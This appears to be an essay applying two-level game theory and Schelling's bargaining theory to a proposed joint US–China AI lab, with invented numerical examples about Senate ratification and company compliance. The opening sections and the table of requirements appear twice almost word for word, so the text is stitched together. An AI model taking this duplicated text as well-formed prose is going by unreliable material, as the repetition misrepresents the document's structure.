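# Two-level bargaining over a joint AI lab when governments do not own their AI companies

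## What a joint US–China AI lab would ask governments to deliver

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Officials and commentators in both countries often describe a race between the two for economic and military supremacy. Some writers on AI policy propose ending that race by pooling, which means combining the staff, models and computing power of rival labs in one jointly governed project.

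Such an agreement would be hard to carry out even if both leaders wanted it. An American president can sign a deal with China, but private shareholders own the American labs, Congress controls federal money, and courts can overturn a president's orders. Most observers expect China's leaders to face fewer such hurdles. Political scientists call this a two-level game because a negotiator bargains abroad and must also win approval at home. The need for approval might make the United States an unreliable partner, or it might let American negotiators refuse demands that a government with fewer domestic constraints would have to meet.

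### The proposal for a merged lab

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, worked out one version of pooling in some detail in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. Their essay appeared in April 2025 in Lawfare, an online magazine on law and national security.

The case for a joint lab starts from the danger of racing. Coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out, so a country that saw itself falling behind would have a reason to attack before its rival's lead became permanent. Mutual disarmament, the remedy of the nuclear age, would require giving up too much, the argument goes. A state that gives up warheads can spend the money on hospitals, but a state that gives up frontier AI also gives up the medicine, science and growth that AI might bring. Unlike warheads, however, AI models are software,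 so a leader can give its rival a copy of its best model without losing the use of it. A bare promise to share would not be credible, since either side could secretly build something better and hand over the inferior version. The proposed solution is a joint lab that has to be the best in the world, because as long as it is, each government knows that its own access puts it at the frontier.

The design begins with two leading labs merging their talent, knowledge and intellectual property. Their example, for which they suggest the name OpenSeek, joins OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with the Chinese company DeepSeek. Goldstein and Salib (2025) had noted a month earlier, in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, that DeepSeek's r1 model matched recent American reasoning models. Both governments would channel their AI investment into the lab and back it with favourable regulation.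 The lab would train one base model and adjust it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The two countries would also split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally, because a state with the best model but a ten-thousandth of its rival's computing power would still be outmatched.

The terms for the two companies in the example are roughly those below. The entries on law list what "regulatory support" would have to cover.

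| What the lab needs | From the American government | From the Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | OpenAI's strongest staff, working beside Chinese colleagues | DeepSeek's strongest staff, working beside American colleagues |
| Models and know-how | OpenAI's models, training methods and intellectual property | DeepSeek's models, training methods and intellectual property |
| Money | Federal investment in AI | State investment in AI |
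| Legal permission | Clearance under export, antitrust and foreign-investment law | Clearance under China's own technology and investment controls |
| Inference compute | Acceptance that China runs about as much as the United States | An honest account of how much China already has |

Goldstein and Salib expect the lab to attract researchers by offering the highest pay, the best colleagues and the most resources. They do not explain how the American government would get OpenAI's models and trade secrets, or how the Chinese government would get DeepSeek's, whether by purchase, by order or by consent. This gap is common. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda also published in 2025, leaves open how a centralised American project could "bring in" other developers, and that project would have no foreign partner.

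## What a joint US–China AI lab would ask governments to deliver

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Officials and commentators in the United States and China often describe the contest between the two countries as a race for economic and military supremacy. Some writers on AI policy propose ending that race by pooling the staff, models and computing power of rival labs in one jointly governed project.

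An agreement to create a joint lab would be hard to carry out even if both leaders wanted it. An American president can sign a deal with China, but private shareholders own the American labs, Congress controls federal money, and courts can overturn a president's orders. Most observers expect China's leaders to face fewer such hurdles. Political scientists call this a two-level game, in which a negotiator bargains abroad and must also win approval at home. The need for approval might make the United States an unreliable partner, or it might let American negotiators refuse demands that a less constrained government would have to meet.

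### The proposal for a merged lab

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* works out one version of pooling in some detail. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, published the essay in April 2025 in Lawfare, an online magazine on law and national security.

The argument for a joint lab starts with the danger of racing. Coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out, so a country that saw itself falling behind would have a reason to attack before its rival's lead became permanent. Its proponents think mutual disarmament, the nuclear-age remedy, would sacrifice too much. Giving up warheads frees money for hospitals, but giving up frontier AI also means giving up the medicine, science and growth it might bring. Because AI models are software, however, a leader can give its rival a copy of its best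 model and keep using it. A promise to share would not be credible on its own, since either side could secretly build a better model and hand over the inferior one. The proposed solution is a joint lab that remains the best in the world, so that each government knows its own access puts it at the frontier.

The design begins by merging the talent, knowledge and intellectual property of two leading labs. Their example joins OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with the Chinese company DeepSeek, and they suggest the name OpenSeek. Goldstein and Salib (2025) had noted a month earlier, in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, that DeepSeek's r1 model matched recent American reasoning models. Both governments would channel their AI investment into the lab and back it with favourable regulation. The lab would train one base model and then adjust it into two versions, one for each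 country's politics and values. The two countries would also split inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally, because a state with the best model but a ten-thousandth of its rival's computing power would still be outmatched.

The terms for the two companies in the example are roughly as follows. The row on legal permission specifies what favourable regulation would have to cover.

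| What the lab needs | From the American government | From the Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | OpenAI's strongest staff, working beside Chinese colleagues | DeepSeek's strongest staff, working beside American colleagues |
| Models and know-how | OpenAI's models, training methods and intellectual property | DeepSeek's models, training methods and intellectual property |
| Money | Federal investment in AI | State investment in AI |
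| Legal permission | Clearance under export, antitrust and foreign-investment law | Clearance under China's own technology and investment controls |
| Inference compute | Acceptance that China runs about as much as the United States | An honest account of how much China already has |

Goldstein and Salib argue that the lab would attract researchers by offering the highest pay, the best colleagues and the most resources. But they do not explain how the American government would get OpenAI's models and trade secrets, or how the Chinese government would get DeepSeek's, whether by purchase, order or consent. This gap is common. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as an open question how a centralised American project could bring in other AI developers, a problem that arises even without a Chinese partner.

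The design also implies a demand that Goldstein and Salib do not list. A merger of two firms leaves Anthropic, Google and every other American lab free to overtake the joint one. Once one of them did, the American government could again get a better model than the Chinese government, and the race would resume. To keep the joint lab ahead, Washington would have to absorb the other American firms, hold them back or outspend them, and Beijing would have to do the same with Chinese firms.

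Relations between the US and Chinese AI industries are a poor starting point for a joint lab. Soon after DeepSeek released r1, OpenAI accused the company of stealing components of ChatGPT, and it repeated the accusation in a letter to a congressional committee in February 2026, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2026). American AI companies officially refuse Chinese users, and Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back*. Even the two governments' talks about AI risk have much more modest goals than a merger. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating them as a negotiation over mutual limits.

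### Bonn, 1978

The standard account of how approval at home shapes a bargain abroad comes from the political scientist Robert Putnam. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) opens with the 1978 Bonn summit of the leading Western economies, held while the world was recovering poorly from the first oil shock. The Carter administration wanted Germany and Japan to spend more and pull the other economies along. The Germans and Japanese replied that prudent managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts, and the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, complained about how much oil America imported.

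At Bonn the leaders traded promises. Schmidt promised extra stimulus worth 1 per cent of national output, Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980, and the Japanese prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth. The governments kept nearly all of these promises, though American oil prices did not reach world levels until October 1981.

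Putnam explains this by arguing that each government contained a minority that already wanted what the foreigners were demanding. Some of Schmidt's own officials favoured stimulus but could not get it past the finance ministry and the central bank. Schmidt privately agreed with them but acted reluctant in public and, in the words of his advisers, "let himself be pushed". American officials who wanted a tougher energy policy occasionally invited foreign counterparts to press Washington harder. Congress had blocked the decontrol of oil prices under three presidents, and in April 1979 Carter bypassed it with an administrative decision. Putnam concedes that it is hard to prove these policies would have failed without the summit.

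The Bonn case fits a joint lab imperfectly. The governments at Bonn already had power over budgets and price controls, even if a rival faction shared it. None of them had promised another country a private company's property.

### The terms of a two-level game

Putnam divides a negotiation into two levels. At Level I, the negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative deal. At Level II, each side's constituents separately decide whether to accept it. In practice the levels overlap, because negotiators guess how their constituents will react before they offer anything.

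Ratification here means any domestic approval, formal or informal, that a deal needs to take effect. If a debtor government agrees to an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the country's labour unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed, although nobody has voted. A ratifier is any domestic actor able to block or undo the deal. Both sides must accept the same text, so a ratifier who amends it has in effect rejected it until the other side agrees to the change.

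A side's win-set is the set of deals that its ratifiers would accept. Agreement is possible only where the two win-sets overlap, and larger win-sets are more likely to overlap. In the long talks between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands, one capital or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons. Once it was clear that the win-sets did not overlap, Putnam writes, war was "virtually inevitable".

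A government may sign a deal and then fail to get it carried out at home, whatever it intended. Putnam called this involuntary defection, as distinct from the deliberate cheating for gain that theorists of cooperation usually worry about. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a way of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress refused to go along. Similarly, a president might promise in good faith to deliver OpenAI's models and then be blocked by OpenAI's directors or a judge. China would have received nothing and would struggle to tell whether the president had tried. Putnam notes that a negotiator can also pass off a deliberate breach as an involuntary one.

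### What makes a win-set large or small

According to Putnam, the size of a win-set depends on the preferences and coalitions of people at home, the institutions through which they decide, and the negotiators' tactics.

Preferences matter because ratifiers choose between the deal on the table and no deal. The less they would lose if talks failed, the fewer deals they accept. Without a joint lab, the AI race continues. A senator who expects the United States to win that race easily has little reason to approve any merger with DeepSeek. One who expects the race to end in war, or in AI systems that nobody controls, could accept quite unfair terms to stop it.

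The size of the win-set also depends on how domestic opinion divides. Sometimes everyone wants the same thing and differs only about how hard to push, as Americans did over arms talks with the Soviet Union. Hawks then shrink the win-set. But division can enlarge it if people want different things. To adapt an example from Putnam, suppose 45 per cent of ratifiers would accept only a lab that shares safety research, 45 per cent would accept only one that shares commercial products, and 10 per cent would accept either. Each design then beats no deal by 55 to 45, so the negotiator has two deals to offer. If 90 per cent would accept only the safety lab and 10 per cent would accept either, the country is more united but the negotiator has only one deal to offer.

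Interests in AI seem to cut across borders, at least in simulation. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of automated policy analysis, had language models play thirteen actors, including both governments, chipmakers and AI labs, in the dispute over America's 2022 controls on advanced chips. The actors' positions followed their interests more than their nationality. The simulated Chinese government, for example, preferred to keep the controls because they justified its drive for self-reliance. Yet when the actors could commit to joint projects, they formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese actors. Role-playing language models are weak evidence about real companies, and the dispute was over chips rather than a joint lab. Still, the simulation does not support the hope that shared interests alone would produce such a lab.

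Institutions affect the win-set more mechanically. Requiring two-thirds of the votes leaves a smaller win-set than requiring half. Strong party discipline enlarges the win-set, since a leader can count on more votes. A habit of seeking the widest consensus before acting, which Putnam attributes to Japan, reduces it.

Negotiators can buy support with side-payments, as the Carter White House did when it offered public works projects to wavering senators before the vote on the Panama Canal treaty. Putnam advises judging a concession by the votes it wins rather than its value to the nation as a whole. By that standard, a Chinese promise that pleases only people who already favour a joint lab is worth nothing, and a smaller one that wins over an undecided senator is worth a lot. Popular leaders also win support at home more easily, so each leader has an interest in the other's popularity.

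A leader can also block a deal that would have passed. Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80 per cent of the American public and the Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty in 1919 with certain reservations. Britain and France could have tolerated these reservations, but Woodrow Wilson refused them.

### The American routes to approval

In the American case, the institutions offer a choice of routes, each with a different set of ratifiers.

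A treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block one when all 100 vote (Congressional Research Service, *Senate Consideration of Treaties*, 2026). The Senate can also attach reservations that change what the United States owes under the treaty (Mulligan, *International Law and Agreements*, 2023). The president cannot ratify without accepting them, and the other country must accept them too, so in Putnam's terms a reservation reopens the talks.

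A congressional-executive agreement goes through both houses of Congress as ordinary legislation does. *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a guide from the American Society of International Law, reports the prevailing view that a president may use this route wherever a treaty would do, though some senators have disagreed. By custom, the choice depends on the subject. Brookings (2020) describes treaties as the usual form for arms control and human rights, and agreements through both houses as common for trade and other matters that fall under Congress's own powers. A joint lab would be a commercial merger with the strategic importance of an arms treaty, so custom doesn't clearly indicate which form to use.

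A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional authority and needs no vote in either house. The limits of that authority are disputed, and courts have said little about them. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists recent agreements for which the State Department cited only the president's constitutional powers, including the one that set up a joint investment fund with Ukraine. A joint lab would go much further than that fund, because its main assets belong to companies, not the government.

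Presidents can also sign non-binding instruments, such as the June 2026 memorandum of understanding with Iran. These are quick, but Mulligan stresses that they do not change existing law. A memorandum on a joint lab would not lift any export control that Congress had written into statute.

Most international agreements the United States makes do not go through the Senate's two-thirds vote. Between 1939 and 1989 it concluded 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, according to State Department figures reproduced in The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*. Treaties made up less than 6 per cent of the total. These counts don't measure importance, though, and a merger with a Chinese lab would hardly be routine. Congress can also block the easier routes, and has in the past barred presidents from joining certain kinds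 of agreement without the Senate's consent or a statute.

Whichever route a president chose, the joint lab would need public money, which only Congress can appropriate under the Constitution. Many agreements also need a statute before American courts will enforce them. The House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties, would vote on the budget of a lab that is supposed to own more computing power than anyone else in the world.

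### Ratifiers without a constitutional role

Putnam's broad definition includes people the Constitution never mentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) observes that US companies currently seem more motivated and able to build powerful AI than the government. It treats this difference as less important because the government already buys AI from these firms for military use and could become more closely involved with them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* likewise sees corporate and state control converging, but does not expect full nationalisation soon. For now, a president who wanted to merge OpenAI with DeepSeek would have to deal with OpenAI's owners and managers.

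Investors would compare their share of a state-backed lab with what they expect to earn if the company stays independent. The directors would have to approve a voluntary merger and could sue over a forced one. A president with the 67 Senate votes needed to ratify a treaty might still lack the agreement of both the investors and the directors.

Staff have a different kind of veto, because a joint lab fails if they leave. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) analysed American AI researchers as "veto players", actors who must agree before the status quo can change. In the case it examined, the government and the managers of several organisations wanted more work on autonomous weapons, and many researchers did not. The researchers had some successes, which the paper attributes to their cohesion and to how far their views were from those of the other players. A joint lab might well split researchers,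 since the same person could welcome an end to the race but refuse to work for two governments.

Lobbies press Congress and the agencies before any deal exists. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists AI companies' influence among the ways governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, though he classes it as reversible. Chip controls also have their own supporters. Fudan University scholars in Shanghai observed in 2026 that domestic pressure in the United States to tighten controls on China had not diminished, and an equal split of inference compute would conflict directly with that pressure.

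Authority is also divided within the executive branch. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names nine American bodies involved in governing frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models, deciding on their release or conducting diplomacy with China about them. It adds that China has a parallel problem with a different structure. That is a reason to be cautious about assuming that Beijing can simply give the order.

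### Weakness or leverage

Formal work on AI agreements has mostly left out this domestic level. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between two governments, but takes each nation's payoffs as given and leaves racing among domestic labs to separate papers. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, designs a broker that would arrange cooperation between labs for a fee. Kapelko notes that a cross-border deal would need several layers of approval under American and Chinese controls, but only as an open problem. No published study appears to apply two-level games to AI pooling, so this report's application of them is its own reasoning.

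Putnam gives two opposing answers on how domestic limits affect American bargaining power. The first is that they weaken it, because the separation of powers raises the odds of involuntary defection and makes other countries warier of American promises. A partner that doubts a deal will survive American domestic politics will want more in return for signing it, and has a motive to exaggerate its doubt. China could ask for chips or model weights in advance, in case the Senate rejects the deal.

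On the second, the limits strengthen Washington. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator who visibly cannot concede often gets better terms, a claim now known as the Schelling conjecture. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state kept reminding the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the result. Putnam adds that a dictatorship's diplomats cannot so credibly claim that domestic opinion prevents them from accepting a bad deal. If that holds for Beijing, its greater freedom of action would somewhat weaken its bargaining position.

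The two answers are compatible only when a negotiator achieves Putnam's ideal, which is to persuade the other side that the proposed deal is sure to pass at home but that one slightly better for the other side would fail. Carter did this in 1978. He sent the Senate majority leader, Robert Byrd, to Bonn before the summit, and convinced Schmidt that freeing oil prices at once was politically impossible but that freeing them by 1981 was feasible. A president offering a joint lab would need someone who could speak for the Senate with Byrd's authority, and someone else who could do the same for OpenAI's shareholders.

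## When domestic limits help a negotiator and when they hurt

Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain from having no room to give way. In bargaining, he wrote, "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate". *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), starts with a buyer and a seller who would both accept any price within some range rather than lose the sale. Each could always give way a little more, and each knows this about the other, so logic alone does not settle the price. Schelling thought that tactics settle it, above all giving up one's own freedom of choice where the other side can see.

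Schelling's "An Essay on Bargaining" gives the example of a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who hopes to pay $16,000. The buyer can swear that $16,000 is the limit, but the seller has no reason to believe it. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person and will lose $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. With the bet, any higher price would cost him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. $16,000 is now his real limit, and the seller can accept it or keep the house.

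A legislature can do the same for a government. Schelling describes an American executive bargaining over tariffs or the uses of foreign aid. If the executive is free to make any deal it can, foreign governments will expect it to concede rather than end the talks, and it may. But if a statute fixes its position, and Congress clearly won't meet again in time to change it, foreign governments have to work within the statute.

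The tactic works only if the other side sees the limit and believes in it. The third person must also be hard to reach. Otherwise the seller could offer the buyer's friend a small sum to call off the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 and leave the friend with nothing if the friend refuses. In talks over a joint AI lab, China could hardly pay a third of US senators to lower their demands, but it could make OpenAI's investors an offer, since any merger would put a price on their shares anyway.

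Both sides may be able to bind themselves. If the buyer has sworn to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller has already mailed a letter swearing to take no less than $19,000, there is no sale. Schelling added that democratic and totalitarian governments may differ in how well public opinion can bind them, but he did not judge which has the advantage.

### A bargain in invented numbers

Suppose the United States and China are bargaining over x, the American share of a joint lab, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the rest going to China. The United States would rather keep racing than accept less than 40, and China would rather keep racing than accept an American share above 70. These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

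A deal at x gives Washington x − 40 points more than its no-deal outcome and gives Beijing 70 − x points more. A standard prediction, due to the mathematician John Nash, is that the two sides settle on the x that makes the product of their gains as large as possible:

(x − 40)(70 − x) = −x² + 110x − 2,800

The slope of this curve is 110 − 2x, which is zero at x = 55. Each side then gains 15 points, half of the 30 between 40 and 70.

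Now add a Senate that rejects any American share below some minimum. Both governments know the minimum, and the Senate will not budge.

| Senate minimum | American share agreed | Washington's gain | Beijing's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 15 | 15 |
| 50 | 55 | 15 | 15 |
| 60 | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| 75 | No deal | 0 | 0 |

A Senate minimum of 50 has no effect because the governments were going to agree on 55 anyway. A minimum of 60 rules out 55, and the product of the two governments' gains shrinks with every step above 55 (it is 200 at 60 and 189 at 61), so they agree on 60 and Washington gains five points. At 75 the Senate wants more than Beijing will give, and both countries go back to racing. The president would do best if the Senate's minimum were just under 70, and would gain nothing if it were 71.

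*Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations* (Milner and Rosendorff, 1997) reached a similar result for an executive negotiating a trade agreement that its legislature must accept. Without elections, a hawkish legislature wins concessions from the foreign country only if it is not too hawkish. This result depends on the executive being able to predict what the legislature will accept.

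The finding that a minimum of 50 has no effect is more fragile, because it depends on Nash's formula. Milner and Rosendorff also used that formula, with satisfaction rising and falling linearly, and Butler (2004), in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, argues that combining the two leaves out compromise that one should expect. Butler also works through an alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. With a Senate minimum of 50, Washington can still hope for 30 points but Beijing for only 20. Equal fractions then require (x − 40)/30 = (70 − x)/20, which gives x = 58. By this rule, a minimum of 50 gains Washington three points because it rules out Beijing's best outcomes, even though nobody expected to reach them. A minimum of 60 gives x = 62.5.

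### When both sides have limits

Beijing also needs domestic approval for a deal. Formal work on the Schelling conjecture had generally given only one side a domestic limit, but Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, built a model in which both sides have one. If one negotiator's limit is strict and the other's is loose or moderate, the negotiator with the strict limit gets a better deal than if neither had a limit, and the other gets a worse one. In the invented example, suppose China's ratifiers refuse to let the American share exceed 65. Washington still gets 60 if the Senate will accept no less. But if China's ratifiers refuse anything above 58, no share can win approval in both countries, even though both leaders would happily have signed at 55.

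Tarar's result depends on each side knowing how tight the other's limit is. Without full knowledge, the model can produce the opposite of what Schelling's argument predicts. It then also has an equilibrium in which agreement takes so long that both sides end up worse off than if neither had a limit.

Leaders can also create limits by making promises in public. Levenotoğlu and Tarar (2005), in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, assumed that a leader who backs down from a public promise suffers politically at home, which gives the promise leverage abroad. But when backing down would hurt both leaders about equally, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which each makes a high public demand to avoid being the only one without leverage, and both end up worse off. In *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (2009), which applies the idea to confrontations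 that can end in fighting, war becomes possible when both sides use the tactic. This result gives governments a reason to talk in secret. It also suggests treating some claims that an issue cannot be divided, such as "we will never share our best model", as bargaining moves that still leave room for compromise.

How much a public demand achieves depends partly on what it leaves the other side. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, turned Schelling's essay into a model in which two players simultaneously name the share of a pie they want. If the demands add up to more than the pie, each player either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer, and the penalty for accepting grows with how far the player has to retreat. A greedy demand can therefore backfire by making the opponent's retreat so long that sticking becomes the better choice.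 When the penalties are very large for both players, and they cannot hold each other to a course that both would want to renegotiate, the model predicts a single division, which depends on the players' patience and the ratio of their penalties. A president who would lose office over sharing computing power thus gains little from that risk if the Chinese leader would face an equal penalty.

### When nobody knows what will pass

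The Senate's minimum was common knowledge in the example so far. Suppose instead that neither government knows it, and that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 80. Beijing makes one final offer, Washington accepts any offer that is better for it than racing, and the Senate votes.

An offer of x between 50 and 80 passes with probability (x − 50)/30. Beijing gains 70 − x if it passes and nothing if it fails, so its expected gain is

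(70 − x)(x − 50)/30

The numerator equals −x² + 120x − 3,500, and its slope, 120 − 2x, is zero at x = 60. Beijing's best offer is therefore 60, which the Senate approves with probability 10/30, or 1/3. A higher offer would pass more often, but Beijing would gain less from each approval. At 65, the Senate would approve half the time and Beijing would gain only 5 points when it did, so its average gain would be 2.5 points, compared with 3.3 at 60.

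Both sides do worse when Beijing does not know the minimum. If Beijing knew it, it could offer exactly that whenever the minimum was 70 or less, which happens two times in three. Not knowing halves the number of deals. It also halves the points each side can expect, from 13.3 to 6.7 for Washington and from 6.7 to 3.3 for Beijing.

If Beijing gets to make the final offer, Washington is still better off with a Senate than without one. With no Senate to satisfy, Beijing could offer 40 and leave Washington with no gain. But for a president who could otherwise have bargained as an equal and taken 55, the expected gain would fall from 15 points to 6.7. Whether an unpredictable Senate helps therefore depends on how weak the president's position would be without it.

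Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, showed that the effect of domestic limits depends on who is uncertain about them. When only the foreign government lacks this information, the limits may or may not strengthen the negotiator, but they do not make ratification harder, because a president who knew the Senate's minimum would turn down an offer that could not pass. When the negotiator is also unsure what constituents will accept, ratification can fail, although the negotiator's expected payoff may still be higher than without the limit. The invented example fits this second case. Iida's *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* (1996) also traced ratification failures to incomplete information about the preferences of domestic actors.

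One remedy is to ask the senators beforehand, as presidents do, but they may overstate their demands. In Iida's 1996 model, constituents have an incentive to vote strategically if they know that the negotiator will poll them before the talks or that a rejected deal will be renegotiated, and this tightens the limits at home. For example, a senator who would accept 55 has reason to tell the White House that the minimum is 65.

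Milner and Rosendorff found that uncertainty can reverse the benefit of a hawkish legislature. In their model, an election makes the executive unsure of the legislature's preferences. Greater division between the two branches then makes ratification fail more often, makes the expected agreement more protectionist, and reduces the executive's influence over the foreign country. A joint lab would take years to negotiate and build, so at least one congressional election would almost certainly occur during that time.

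A leader can sometimes choose whether to have a veto player. Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, asked when a negotiator would willingly give an agent the power to block a deal. The answer depends on what the foreign government knows and how closely the agent's preferences match the negotiator's. If the foreign government is unsure what the negotiator wants, the negotiator will refuse a veto to an agent with extreme views but grant one to a surprisingly wide range of other agents. The negotiator benefits because granting the veto gives the foreign government information it would not otherwise get.

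An American president makes roughly this choice when deciding how to get an agreement approved. A treaty would give the veto to 34 senators, while a statute would give it to a majority of either house, a different and perhaps less extreme agent. Mo's result suggests that a treaty, though more demanding, can be worth pursuing if the senators' views are reasonably close to the president's. It is a poor choice if the 34 most hostile senators would reject any agreement.

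### Ratifiers who can wait

The Senate in the example has a fixed minimum, as if its members compared each offer only with permanent failure. Real legislators can reject a deal because they expect the negotiators to come back with a better one. *Strategic Ratification* (Humphreys, 2007) models this possibility. Two negotiators take turns making offers, and a ratifier on one side must approve whatever they agree on. If the ratifier refuses, the talks go into another round. All three regard permanent failure as the worst outcome and would prefer to settle sooner.

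Under those assumptions every possible deal lies inside the ratifier's win-set, so most earlier models would give the ratifier no influence. Humphreys found that it usually does have influence. If the ratifier prefers its own negotiator's proposal to the foreign negotiator's by enough to justify waiting a round, the whole bargain shifts in its own negotiator's favor, and it shifts further if the ratifier is patient.

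Humphreys's formula for dividing a dollar shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each negotiator values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents today. Without a ratifier, the foreign negotiator opens by offering the home side about 47 cents. If the home side has a ratifier who receives a small slice of its share and values next round's dollar at 95 cents, the opening offer rises to about 66 cents, the same as if the foreign negotiator were bargaining directly with the ratifier. If the ratifier gets no slice, the effect disappears, because a ratifier who gains nothing from a better deal has no reason to wait for one.

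In the simpler example, a senator who fears an AI race and would accept an American share of 40 to stop it gives the president no leverage. In Humphreys's model, the same senator can vote down a share of 55 to get 60, provided the talks can resume and the senator can bear to wait. The second condition is hard to meet, because a senator who believes that each month of racing brings a catastrophe closer cannot wait.

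However, a ratifier can leave both negotiators worse off when they are very impatient and few compromises would suit them both. In one of Humphreys's examples, the foreign negotiator has to win the ratifier's approval with a concession that the home negotiator dislikes, and the two negotiators' payoffs drop from 9 and 10 to 8.3 and 9.7.

Humphreys also found that disagreement between a negotiator and the ratifier at home helps the negotiator if it concerns the issue that divides the two countries. It hurts if it concerns an issue on which the two negotiators agree, because the other country can win the ratifier over with a concession there and give the negotiator nothing. Suppose Washington and Beijing are fighting over computing power but both want the joint lab to keep its research secret, while many senators want publication. Beijing could then win the senators' votes by offering to publish,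 without giving up any computing power.

### Rivals and elections

An earlier model by Mo, from 1994, lets domestic groups do more than approve or reject a deal. They share in the prize, and any of them may later become the one who makes offers. Stronger domestic players can help their own side, because a foreign government gains less from delay if it may soon face someone more demanding. But Mo also found that a domestic player with a veto can do harm by becoming more demanding. Humphreys traces both effects to the assumption that rivals can replace the negotiator. If the chance of replacement is zero, the veto player makes no difference to the outcome. The assumption seems reasonable for a project meant to last many years, since China's negotiators would certainly consider who might succeed the current president.

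*Re-election and Renegotiation* (2018) examines agreements that are signed before an election and become the starting point for new talks afterwards. The threat of a change of government can make agreement easier or make talks fail, and it affects how the two countries split the gains. The effect depends on whether the governments' disagreements with each other line up with their disagreements with their own voters.

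*In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) extends the argument beyond the Senate. It points out that formal ratification is rare and that leaders worry about international deals mainly because voters can vote them out of office. That may apply to a joint lab that a president tried to create by executive agreement.

Elections can affect bargaining differently from ratification. In a 2008 model of climate talks, two governments bargain over how much each will contribute to a public good that benefits both, such as a stable climate. If voters or legislators must ratify the agreement, contributions never exceed what the governments would have agreed on without domestic limits. If the government faces an election instead, contributions can exceed that level. The model assumes that the government cares more about staying in office than about the terms of the agreement, and that voters do not punish it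 for failing to reach one. Reducing the danger of an AI race is also a public good, so voters alarmed about AI could push a reluctant government to contribute more to a joint lab. But the second assumption seems doubtful in that case, because alarmed voters might well punish a government that failed to reach an agreement.

### When the companies may not comply

In Humphreys's model a ratified deal takes effect at once, but a joint lab would also need the companies' cooperation. Suppose they comply with probability 0.75. If they refuse, Beijing loses 30 points, because it has already shared its own models and delayed its own projects, while Washington neither gains nor loses.

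Beijing's expected gain from a deal at x is now

0.75(70 − x) − 0.25 × 30 = 52.5 − 0.75x − 7.5 = 45 − 0.75x

This equals 0.75(60 − x), which is positive only when x is below 60, so Beijing's ceiling has fallen from 70 to 60. Washington's expected gain is 0.75(x − 40), since a failed deal costs it nothing, and its floor stays at 40. The product to maximise is

0.75² × (x − 40)(60 − x)

It peaks at x = 50, halfway between 40 and 60. Washington's share has dropped by five points, and each side's expected gain has halved, from 15 points to 0.75 × 10 = 7.5.

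The Senate minimum of 60 was worth five extra points to Washington when the companies were certain to comply. Now that they might not, Beijing's expected gain at 60 is zero, so the minimum leaves no room for a deal. A minimum of 55 would still help Washington a little, since it would raise the share from 50 to 55 and leave Beijing an expected gain of 3.75.

More generally, if the companies comply with probability p and failure costs Beijing L points, Beijing's ceiling is 70 − L(1 − p)/p. With p = 0.9 and L = 30, the ceiling is about 67, so a deal that meets the Senate's minimum of 60 is possible again. With p = 0.5, the ceiling falls to 40, the same as Washington's floor, so no deal would leave both sides better off, even without a Senate.

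The algebra also suggests two remedies, both of which Schelling discussed in other settings. One is to break a large exchange into small steps, so that neither side risks much at a time. If Beijing lost 3 points from a failure instead of 30, its ceiling would be 69. Research staff and money can move in stages, but the most valuable item, the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), is hard to split because the weights are useful as soon as the recipient has all of them.

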